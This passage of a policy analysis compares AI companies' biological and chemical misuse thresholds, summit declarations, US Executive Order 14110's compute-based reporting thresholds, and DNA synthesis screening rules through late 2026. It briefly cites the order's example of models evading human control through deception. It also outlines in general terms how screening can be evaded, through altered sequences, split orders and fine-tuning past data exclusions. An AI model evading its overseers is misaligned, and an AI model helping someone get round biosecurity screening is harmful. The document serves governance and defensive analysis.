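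| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Biological and chemical | The model gives novices the help they need to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can engineer a biological threat with laboratory tools and no human intervention |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN | The model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |

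*CB Threat Models* sets out Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, and gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. CB-1 requires help with both obtaining a weapon and deploying it. OpenAI's lower threshold, "High", requires only help with creating one. If tests showed that a model helped novices to produce a known agent but not to spread it, then under the published wording the model would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Anthropic's.

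Google DeepMind describes the attacker by resources instead of training. A wealthy group without scientists and a trained biologist without money are very different cases under the other two policies, but both might count as having low to medium resources under Google DeepMind's. The company's threshold also depends on expected harm, which combines the likelihood of an attack with its consequences. An evaluator can test whether a model answers laboratory questions correctly, but to estimate expected harm, the company must also assume how many people would attempt an attack and how often they would succeed.

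None of these definitions includes a number. The critical commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* notes that OpenAI's threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. The same objection applies to "significantly" in Anthropic's definition. The commentary also treats biological and chemical misuse as a relatively low-stakes problem for models a company runs on its own servers, because small incidents would probably occur and come to light before large ones, and the company could then withdraw the model. That argument assumes that the first serious attempt is small, and it doesn't help with open models, which nobody can recall, as the Bletchley roundtable noted.

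Anthropic and OpenAI have both narrowed the group of weapons in their policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* had a single category for chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats, which the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced with "Biological and Chemical". Anthropic's 2024 policy also used CBRN, according to *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, while its 2026 thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The ministers at Seoul used the same pair, though nothing shows that the companies took it from them. A simpler explanation is that a chatbot cannot supply nuclear material, which is probably also why the UK's Annex B omits nuclear weapons.

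Google DeepMind and the EU Code of Practice have both kept the larger group, so a company can end up using one category in its own policy and another for a regulator. OpenAI (2026) dealt with the overlap by publishing a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which relates its safety practices to the EU Code and to a California law on frontier AI. It wrote that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

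A company can also change a threshold on its own authority. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the newest edition in this comparison, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was the fifth since February. In May, Anthropic had revised the higher biological threshold, CB-2, in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record of changes in company documents, the threshold had previously concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert support, while version 3.3 requires that a model be able to substitute for world-leading specialists from start to finish.

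Anthropic called this a clarification, but the new wording appears to set a higher threshold. A model that made an expert team much faster without replacing any of its members could have met the old description but would probably not meet the new one. The Seoul commitments allow a company to make such changes without the consent of a government or the other signatories, if it is open about them and gives its reasons.

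A developer may still release a model that crosses a threshold. *CB Threat Models* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, had probably crossed CB-1. Anthropic responded with automatic filters that check requests and answers in real time, limits on who could be exempt from those filters, and measures against theft of the model. It judged the remaining catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". This is compatible with the Seoul text, under which a risk becomes intolerable only when mitigation is inadequate, though the developer makes that judgement about its own product.

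### Paris and New Delhi

The Seoul ministers had wanted threshold proposals ready for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, where participants discussed the subject. OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of those talks, notes that developers often set capability thresholds for CBRN, cybersecurity and autonomy, and describes this as part of an emerging consensus. Several participants found it hard to translate between thresholds for what a model can do and thresholds for the risk it poses. The difference between OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions is an example of this problem.

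The Paris summit's declaration includes none of this and does not name biology. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) describes a text about "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI that also covers sustainability, access to technology and the danger of market concentration. Fifty-eight countries signed it, including China. The United States did not sign, nor did the United Kingdom, which had hosted the first summit.

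The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 does not name biology either. The Embassy of India in Belgrade's copy, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), does not contain the words "weapon", "misuse", "risk" or "safety". Its passage on secure and trusted AI recognises the importance of security, voluntary measures by industry and technical solutions, and its passage on science is about giving more researchers access to AI. Companies made separate commitments at the summit. The first concerned evidence on the use of AI and on jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026).

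The embassy lists 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers of the New Delhi Declaration, though press counts differ slightly. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) confirms that the United States and China endorsed the non-binding declaration.

| Government text | United States | China | Words for biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | "biotechnology" |
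| Seoul Declaration, leaders, May 2024 | Signed | Not a signatory | None |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Signed | Not a signatory | "chemical or biological weapons" |
| Paris declaration, February 2025 | Did not sign | Signed | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | None |

The table offers only limited support for the idea that China's participation decides the wording. China did not sign the one text that names biological weapons, but it also did not sign the Seoul leaders' text, which does not mention biology. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley and New Delhi texts, and only the Bletchley text mentions biology.

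The subject of each summit is at least as good an explanation for why the Paris and New Delhi declarations omit biological misuse. Britain called its meeting a safety summit and had circulated a paper on dangerous capabilities beforehand. India organised its declaration around seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and economic growth, none of which was an obvious place to mention weapons. The omission is therefore weak evidence that governments had become less worried about biological misuse. But neither declaration followed up the Seoul ministers' plan for shared thresholds, and companies continued to set and revise their own.

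## Definitions and reporting thresholds for biology in US Executive Order 14110

The companies at Seoul agreed to set their own thresholds. Almost seven months earlier, President Biden had set two in Executive Order 14110, one of them specifically for biological models. His successor has since revoked the order. Both thresholds measured training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A company that crossed one had to report to the government but did not have to stop work on the model.

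The order's wording on biology varies between passages. The table covers sections 2 to 4.2, as the Federal Register printed them. Section 4.4 gives federal agencies separate biosecurity tasks.

| Passage | Who has to act | Words for biology | Level of naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a), policy | Federal agencies | "biotechnology", in a list of security risks | None of the four |
| 3(k), definition | Nobody directly | CBRN weapons | Grouped |
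| 4.1(a), test guidance | NIST, the US standards agency | "biosecurity", with cybersecurity | Paired |
| 4.1(b), test tools | Department of Energy | "biological", one of six kinds of threat | None of the four |
| 4.2(a), test results | Companies | "biological weapons" | Separate |
| 4.2(b), thresholds | Companies | "biological sequence data" | Separate |

### From "biotechnology" to CBRN weapons

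Section 2(a), the first of eight principles for federal agencies, lists biotechnology first among the "most pressing security risks" but, like the Bletchley Declaration, does not name a harm. It places no requirements on companies, and agencies had to follow the principles only "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law".

The definition in section 3(k) is more exact. A "dual-use foundation model" must be broadly trained, have at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and be usable in many contexts. It must also have, or be able to gain, the ability to do tasks that endanger security, the economy or public health. The order's three examples of such tasks are making it much easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, carrying out powerful cyberattacks, and evading human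 control through deception.

Since these are only examples, a model could qualify for its hacking skills alone. Safeguards don't affect whether a model qualifies, so a chatbot that refuses every question about pathogens still meets the definition if it has the underlying ability. This is sensible for a government worried about theft, because someone who stole the model could try to remove the refusals.

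The CBRN example covers models that help non-experts. A model that helped a trained virologist make a pathogen deadlier would not match it, though the definition's broader wording about public health might still apply. Specialised biological models also fit the definition poorly. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, found that most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters, which is too few to qualify. A larger model would still need uses "across a wide range of contexts", and lawyers could argue about whether designing many kinds of protein is enough.

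Section 4.1(a) gave NIST 270 days to start work on guidance and benchmarks for testing harmful capabilities, "such as in the areas of cybersecurity and biosecurity". "Biosecurity" is more informative than "biotechnology" because it refers to protection against dangerous organisms. But it is only an example, and the instruction did not require companies to run any tests.

Section 4.1(b) gave the Department of Energy the same deadline to produce a plan for its evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable tests). At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether models could generate outputs that represent nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to assess abilities that models might soon acquire. The list omits radiological weapons and includes energy security, so it probably reflects the department's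 responsibilities more than a judgement about which dangers AI makes worse.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes "biological threats" as a focus of the order's testing provisions. This is a fair description of the companies' reporting duty, but less so of the Energy Department's task, which lists biology as one of six kinds of threat.

### The interim duty to report biological tests

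Section 4.2(a) required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, potential dual-use foundation models. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the President demand information from industry for national defence. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected the training process and those parameters from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and harmful behaviour.

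NIST was to write guidance for these tests. Until it did, companies had to include the results of any they had run on four subjects:

- lowering the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors;
- finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities;
- using software or tools to influence real or virtual events;
- self-replication.

The reporting duty names biological weapons as one of four subjects. It omits chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, although the definition includes all three. The drafters gave no reason. The danger of contagion is a good reason to ask about biology first, but it does little to justify leaving out chemistry altogether. The clause set only a minimum, so Commerce could have asked for more.

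The duty was also limited to testing "that the company has conducted", so a company that had run no biological tests had no biological results to report. The duty was temporary, because NIST's guidance would later determine which tests were relevant.

The sections also differ on the attacker, with the definition in section 3(k) referring to non-experts and the reporting duty in section 4.2(a) to non-state actors. A terrorist group that employs a microbiologist is a non-state actor but not a non-expert, while a hobbyist working alone is both. So a test with student volunteers would be good evidence for the definition's CBRN example, but it would leave out some of the attackers the reporting duty was meant to cover.

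### The two compute thresholds

Section 4.2(b) left Commerce to define, and regularly update, the technical conditions that would trigger a report. Until Commerce did so, two thresholds applied to models. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23 operations, for models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that represent DNA, RNA or proteins.

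The order set a separate threshold for computing clusters, at a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would reach the biological threshold in about 17 minutes and the general one in eleven and a half days. Real training runs take much longer, because no cluster sustains its theoretical maximum.

It is unclear how the lower threshold fits the definition. The reporting duty applies to companies with "potential dual-use foundation models", but the interim thresholds apply to "any model" above them. Most biological models are too small and too specialised to meet the definition, so if they had to meet it as well, the biological threshold would have covered almost nothing and the drafters would have had little reason to include it. The better reading is that compute alone determined which models were covered until Commerce wrote its own conditions.

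A single threshold at 10^26 operations would have missed all biological models. When the order was new, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* examined nearly a hundred of them and found that leading models had used 10^22 operations or more. The protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had used about 6 × 10^23, six times the biological threshold of 10^23 but less than a hundredth of the general one. More than a dozen other models were within a factor of ten of the biological threshold.

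A specialised model, such as one trained only on proteins, can be capable at this scale because none of its training goes to unrelated subjects. Most of a general language model's training does, so the same number of operations should give the specialised model more biological ability.

The potential harm also differs. In a comment to NIST on its work under the order, SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, shared Sandbrink's concern that biological design tools could make the worst possible harm more severe. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* lists novel viruses among the things design tools can help create.

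The biology part of the reporting duty concerned whether models lowered barriers for non-state actors, but the lower threshold brought in models that would mainly help people who already had expertise. The developer of a protein model could have answered fully without revealing anything about the ceiling of harm. Most such developers would have had no results to report. A later Epoch AI survey found risk-related evaluations for only 2.3% of models, and about two-thirds of the models with evaluations were frontier language models.

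The lower threshold also had a geographical gap. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap finished training xTrimoPGLM-100B in June 2023, four months before the order, so an American reporting duty was unlikely to cover it. Section 4.2(c) proposed that US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, but it addressed cyberattacks and its only interim threshold was 10^26. A foreign laboratory could therefore have rented American computers to train a similar protein model without triggering such a report.

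EU guidelines also use a threshold of 10^23, but it applies only to models that generate language, or images or video from text, as Tech Policy Press' *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law* explains.

### Training compute as a substitute for danger

Compute is a practical trigger because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Two people who know a model's size and the amount of training data should also get roughly the same estimate, whereas they may interpret a phrase such as "serious risk" differently.

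The order's compute threshold is only weakly connected with danger. Epoch AI concluded in a later survey that progress in biological AI seems to depend more on the availability and quality of data than on compute, and that compute might matter even less for abilities related to misuse. The survey's estimates for training runs ranged from 10^17 to 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^23 covers only the largest models, which are not necessarily the most useful to an attacker. Thirty-eight of the surveyed models used GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences. A small model trained on such data could be more concerning than a very large one for crop genetics.

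About one in five of the surveyed models (253) are fine-tuned, meaning that developers took an existing model and trained it further. Fine-tuning usually needs far less compute than the original training. The most common starting point is ESM-2, a family of protein models whose 15-billion-parameter version used roughly 10^22 operations, well below the threshold. The order does not specify whether the compute used to train the original model counts toward the fine-tuned model's total.

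The word "primarily" leaves another gap, which Epoch AI noticed early. Galactica-120B, a language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included protein and genetic databases. But most of the data was text, so the biological threshold probably did not apply. Epoch AI estimated that a model trained with 10^25 operations is typically trained on around ten trillion tokens (the small units into which developers divide data), which could include all of the roughly seven billion protein sequences known at the time. If those proteins averaged 300 amino acids, with one token for each, they would make up about a fifth of the total. Such a model might be better at biology than a specialised one above the lower threshold without its developer having to report it.

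*AI and biosecurity* (2024), a policy article, proposes a different test that would begin with models trained using very large amounts of compute, for example more than 10^26 operations, on very large quantities of biological data. It would add models that use less compute if their training data are especially sensitive and not widely available. This test handles the influenza example better than the order did, and it covers data on protein structure as well as sequence. However, a regulator would have to decide which data are sensitive, and publishing that list could help people who want to cause harm.

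The number of biological models the order's threshold would cover also depended on how fast the field was growing. Epoch AI first estimated that the compute used for these models had increased by eight to ten times a year over six years. At that pace, many would soon have crossed 10^23 operations. Villalobos and Atanasov later used a larger dataset in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* and found rapid growth from 2017 to 2021, followed by a notable slowdown.

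### Evo 2 as a worked example

Evo 2 is an open model of DNA from the Arc Institute, Stanford University, NVIDIA and several partners. It is a convenient test of the thresholds because its developers published the necessary figures. The usual estimate of training compute is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In Evo 2, a token is a single DNA letter. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. About two occur when the model makes a prediction (a multiplication and an addition), and about four more occur when the training process calculates how to adjust the parameter.

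*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, reports that Evo 2 has 40.3 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens. Training therefore took 6 × (40.3 × 10^9) × (9.3 × 10^12), or about 2.25 × 10^24 operations, which matches their estimate. The Nature article, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), rounds the data to nine trillion DNA base pairs, which would change the result only slightly.

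Evo 2 is therefore about 22 times above the biological threshold and about 44 times below the general one. *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners* (2025) compares it with Qwen3, a family of text models. The largest Qwen3 model in that study has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its training used about 3.0 × 10^24 operations, somewhat more than Evo 2's, but this is below the general threshold, and the biological threshold does not apply to text models.

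The table compares Evo 2 with other biological models. The figures come from Brixi and colleagues, except for the smaller Evo 2's compute, which is calculated from the formula. None of the models is close to 10^26 operations.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | 7 billion | 300 billion | 1.26 × 10^22 | No |
| Evo 2, smaller version | 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10^22 | No |
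| xTrimo, largest version | 100 billion | 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
| ESM3, largest version | 98 billion | 771 billion | 1.07 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest version | 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10^24 | Yes |

Two rows show how rough these estimates can be. The smaller Evo 2 model falls just short of the threshold, but its developers call it the 7B model, and using seven billion parameters in the formula gives 1.01 × 10^23, just above the threshold. For ESM3, a protein model, the formula gives 4.5 × 10^23, less than half the published estimate, probably because the developer trained on the same data more than once, which adds compute.

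ESM3 is also more relevant legally than Evo 2 because it came out while the order was in force. AWSInsider's *Bioresearch AI Model Built with AWS, Nvidia Tech Released* (2024) reported that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released ESM3 in June 2024. Evo 2 came out in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

The Evo 2 developers left genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including humans, other animals, plants and fungi) out of the training data. They kept genomes of viruses that infect bacteria. BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year as the largest fully open biological AI* describes the excluded group more narrowly, as viruses that infect humans.

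Brixi and colleagues then tested whether leaving out the data had worked. Evo 2 was poor at predicting the genetic sequences of the excluded viruses. Its scores for mutations in proteins from human viruses did not correlate with how well the mutated proteins worked in experiments. When testers tried to make it generate such proteins, the output was effectively random. But the developers warned that further training for a specific task might get round the exclusion. Since they released the model openly, anyone with suitable data and skills could attempt this.

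If the developers had replaced some of the bacterial DNA in Evo 2's training data with the same amount of DNA from human viruses, training would still have used an estimated 2.25 × 10^24 operations, and the model's position relative to both thresholds would have been the same. However, the model would probably have been more useful to someone planning an attack.

### The proposed reporting rule of September 2024

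Commerce first collected information through a mandatory survey, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline. BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Few makers of biological models would fit that description.

On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a permanent reporting system. A company would notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 operations or planned one within six months (Federal Register, 2024). BIS would then send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer.

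BIS postponed the biological threshold instead of including it in the proposed rule. It explained in the introduction that models trained primarily on biological sequence data, which had the lower threshold of 10^23, "will be addressed in a separate survey". A biological model above 10^26 would still have triggered a report, but the largest in the table would need about 44 times more compute to reach that level.

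BIS gave no reason for the separation, but its estimate of the burden suggests it may have wanted to avoid covering smaller organisations. It expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed the thresholds for models and clusters, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". A threshold of 10^23 could also have covered start-ups and universities, which Epoch AI says produce most publicly documented biological models. The proposal's definition of "company" included academic institutions and research centres, so non-profit status would not have exempted them.

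The wording on biological weapons also changed. In the introduction, BIS repeated the order's request for red-team results on biological weapons and non-state actors. The binding text required only questions about "relevant AI red-team testing" and mentioned biology only within CBRN, in a definition copied from the order. Its list of topics was a minimum, so BIS could still have asked about biological weapons, but a company that read only the binding text would not have known to expect the question.

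The proposal was open for comment until 11 October. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), based on a copy from 15 November, still lists it as not finalised. At that point, the order's interim clause was the only basis for the 10^23 threshold.

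## The US order's biosecurity tasks and what became of them

Section 4.4 of Executive Order 14110 dealt with biological misuse without using compute thresholds. It commissioned two studies of how AI might increase the danger, and it made federal research funding conditional on laboratories buying custom DNA and RNA only from companies that check their orders. CSET considered it the order's most consequential section for biotechnology.

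### Two studies, one on CBRN and one on biology

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had 180 days, until 27 April 2024, to assess how people could misuse AI to create chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. It also had to identify the types of model that presented the biggest risks and recommend rules, oversight and safety tests. DHS completed its report in April and published it in June. In the report, it warned that AI could make it easier for people at every skill level to plan and carry out attacks. It added that weaknesses in existing US rules on biological and chemical security could make dangerous outcomes more likely, whether intentional or not.

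The other study was about biology alone. The Department of Defense had 120 days, until 27 February 2024, to commission it from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The study had to assess how generative models trained on biological data could raise or reduce the risk, and the security implications of training AI on government-owned data. CSET points out that the US government owns, partly funds or helps to supply some of the largest collections of DNA sequences and protein structures. The government may therefore have some control over the data even if it cannot control who trains a model.

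The Academies published *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* in March 2025, after the order was revoked. Its committee found that AI tools could design relatively simple things, such as individual proteins, but not a new virus from scratch, and that no available dataset was good enough to train a model to design one.

Part of that finding was soon out of date. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used versions of the Evo model to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. The team used a well-known bacterial virus as a template, so they did not design the genomes from scratch, but they came closer to doing so than the committee's wording suggested was likely. They still needed physical DNA to find out which designs worked, and section 4.4's third task applied at that step.

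### How synthesis screening works

Nucleic acid synthesis screening means that makers of custom DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Laboratories routinely send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and ships it. Most orders are harmless, but some contain genes for toxins or genes that make a pathogen more dangerous, and scientists can rebuild some viruses entirely from their genetic material.

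A chatbot's advice and a design tool's output are only information until someone turns them into physical material. Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, notes that someone would have to synthesise and test an AI-generated design to learn whether it has any practical use. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis companies as one of the few chokepoints between digital knowledge and biological capability. Screening works the same way whether the customer used a general chatbot, a specialised design tool or no AI at all, so it doesn't require defining which models are dangerous. That definition was a problem for both the UK paper and the order's own thresholds.

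The company's software checks the ordered sequence against a database of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the 2024 US framework defined a stretch of DNA or RNA as a "sequence of concern" if its best match was to an agent on a federal control list, unless the identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated organism or toxin. Without that exception, companies would flag many ordinary genes that a dangerous bacterium shares with its harmless relatives.

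The software examines the order in short stretches called windows. The framework initially set the window at 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA or RNA) or 66 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins). These lengths are almost the same because three nucleotides encode one amino acid, so 198 nucleotides encode 66. Checking the protein as well as the DNA is useful because different nucleotide triplets can encode the same amino acid, so different DNA sequences can produce the same protein.

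The software also has to allow for different starting points. A cell could read the letters ATGGCA as ATG and GCA. It would read TGG if it started one letter later, and GGC if it started two letters later. Each strand has three such readings, so double-stranded DNA has six.

From 13 October 2026, the framework called for screening windows of 50 nucleotides or 16 amino acids. A shorter window can catch smaller fragments of a dangerous gene, but it also produces more chance matches with harmless genes, and staff have to resolve those matches.

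After a match, staff check whether the customer has a legitimate reason for the order, and the company can still ship it if so. If a university virology group ordered part of a regulated virus that it had published on for years, the company would probably confirm the group's identity and purpose and then ship the order. If the same order came from someone with no connection to the life sciences who wanted delivery to a home address, staff should investigate and might refuse. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists both details as warning signs, along with unusual payment methods and requests to mislabel the package. If doubts remain, the company can report the order to the FBI, whose field offices have coordinators for weapons of mass destruction.

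The sequence check is the most vulnerable to AI. CSET explained in 2023 that lists of dangerous sequences are likely to be incomplete, and that a design tool might alter a sequence enough to avoid a match while keeping or increasing the danger. Gammack, who works in the synthetic DNA industry, makes the same argument in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* and adds that AI could help someone split a worrying design into parts that look harmless separately. The customer check depends less on the sequence, since a company can still notice that a buyer has no laboratory. But the 2024 framework required companies to verify a customer's legitimacy only when the software had found a sequence of concern.

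### A purchasing rule for federally funded laboratories

The US health department first published screening guidance in 2010. It covered only double-stranded DNA and recommended searching for stretches of at least 200 base pairs unique to regulated agents. According to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR, the 2023 revision covered every type of DNA and RNA, recommended a window of 50 nucleotides, and included benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. It also recommended that companies start looking, as soon as practical, for any sequence that contributes to disease or toxicity, even one from an unregulated organism.

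Screening was voluntary, but most companies did it, many through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common protocol. Screening costs money and delays orders, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) reported that some US companies and many abroad avoided the expense by not screening.

Section 4.4 gave such companies a commercial reason to change. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a screening framework. It released one on Monday, 29 April 2024, two days after the deadline. Within another 180 days, agencies that fund research were to require grant recipients to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from providers that followed the framework. In September, OSTP added a grace period until April 2025.

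Suppliers declared their own compliance with the framework, a procedure called self-attestation. OSTP's September revisions tightened it a little by requiring someone with authority to sign the declaration and the supplier to renew it every year and promise to tell customers if it stopped complying. These steps made a false statement easier to trace to a person, but they did not test whether the screening worked. The order assigned that testing to DHS, which was to develop a way to stress-test the system and report the results every year.

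About 75% of US life sciences research had federal funding in late 2024, according to an estimate from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A rule tied to that funding covers most legitimate buyers, and many suppliers would not want to lose them. But someone planning an attack alone doesn't need a grant, and CSET concluded that only universal screening, which would require new legislation, could fully address that case.

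### What survived the revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) confirms. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security incorrectly gives the date as 25 January.

The compute thresholds ended with the order. DHS had already finished its report by then, and the Academies published theirs two months later. The screening framework was a separate document, and at least two agencies, the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, had issued notices applying it to their grants. Its requirements were due to take effect by 26 April 2025.

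Nine days after that date, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. It gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August 2025, to revise or replace the framework. Biden's officials had wanted "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening, and the new order used the same three adjectives. It also called for enforcement and, as the Washington Examiner's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* notes, for a strategy to extend screening to work without federal funding. So the two administrations had much the same aim for screening, though Trump's order approached it through laboratory safety instead of AI.

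Accounts differ on whether the 2024 framework remained in force in the meantime. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the funding requirements as "countermanded" by the new order, and ChinaTalk reports that the administration "nixed" the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found no explicit withdrawal, which fits better with the order's instruction to revise or replace the framework. Still, a university had little reason to build a compliance system around rules that OSTP was supposed to change within three months.

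Interested groups used the delay to ask for stricter rules. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium, which works with NIST on screening, recommended that grant recipients buy only from providers that had passed an outside assessment of their sequence screening by 1 January 2026 (Mackelprang, 2025, *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*).

That date passed without a new framework. On 16 July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not determine whether OSTP had revised or replaced either the screening framework or a separate policy on risky research that was due within 120 days. The research policy, dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning work that could have serious consequences for society by giving a biological agent certain harmful properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Mondaq's *New Federal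 Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* explains that the policy replaces the government's 2024 policy on "dual use research of concern", which relied mainly on lists of agents. The new policy may apply to any biological agent if the work could produce one of the specified outcomes.

The stricter part of the 2024 screening framework was due on 13 October 2026. Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, described it as a change from resemblance to function. Companies would have to catch sequences because of what they do, even if they did not resemble anything on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, the government had still not issued the guidance it had promised, so companies had no official explanation of how to judge the function of a sequence that nobody had seen before.

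### The national screening policy of November 2026

The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* identifies it as NSTM-6, the *2026 National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The government will phase it in over 340 days, so it should apply fully from October 2027.

As in section 4.4, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy from suppliers that screen. The main change is that suppliers can no longer qualify just by declaring that they screen.

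| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of compliance | The supplier's own declaration | Certification, with a screening system that NIST has verified |
| Minimum length screened | 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
| Benchtop synthesizers | Built-in screening from October 2026 | The machine must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
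| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and test the screening systems by trying to get past them. This gives NIST much of the testing role that Biden's order had assigned to DHS. Suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. Because compliance affects decisions about federal payments, a false statement may also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government.

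The policy is a clear improvement on self-attestation, but several biosecurity experts have pointed out gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT welcomed it because it will make misuse harder, but worried that someone could order many short pieces of DNA from different suppliers and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese-language account of reporting by the journal Science). The 2024 framework had asked each company to watch for this among its own customers, but one company cannot see what another has sold.

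Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins raised the issue of benchtop synthesizers already in use. The rules apply to new machines, and the policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. She also noted that scientists can modify DNA in many ways without synthesizing it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do so much work in so little time. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding".

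Private buyers remain outside the rules, as they were in 2024. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. Foreign suppliers have some incentive to screen if they want to sell to American universities. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but less so for companies that sell mainly at home. ChinaTalk, which estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, wants screening on the agenda of US–China talks on AI.

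Congress could close the domestic gap. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act in January 2026. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require gene synthesis providers to screen both orders and customers. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and cover every supplier, reseller and benchtop manufacturer in the US market.

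Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in June 2026 urging Congress to require it. The Congressional Research Service observes that the letter would place the responsibility on DNA companies and not on the developers of AI models. But some members of the DNA industry signed too, and Gammack explains that a responsible DNA company might want regulation because a competitor that skips screening can win its customers.

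### Biology in later US texts on AI

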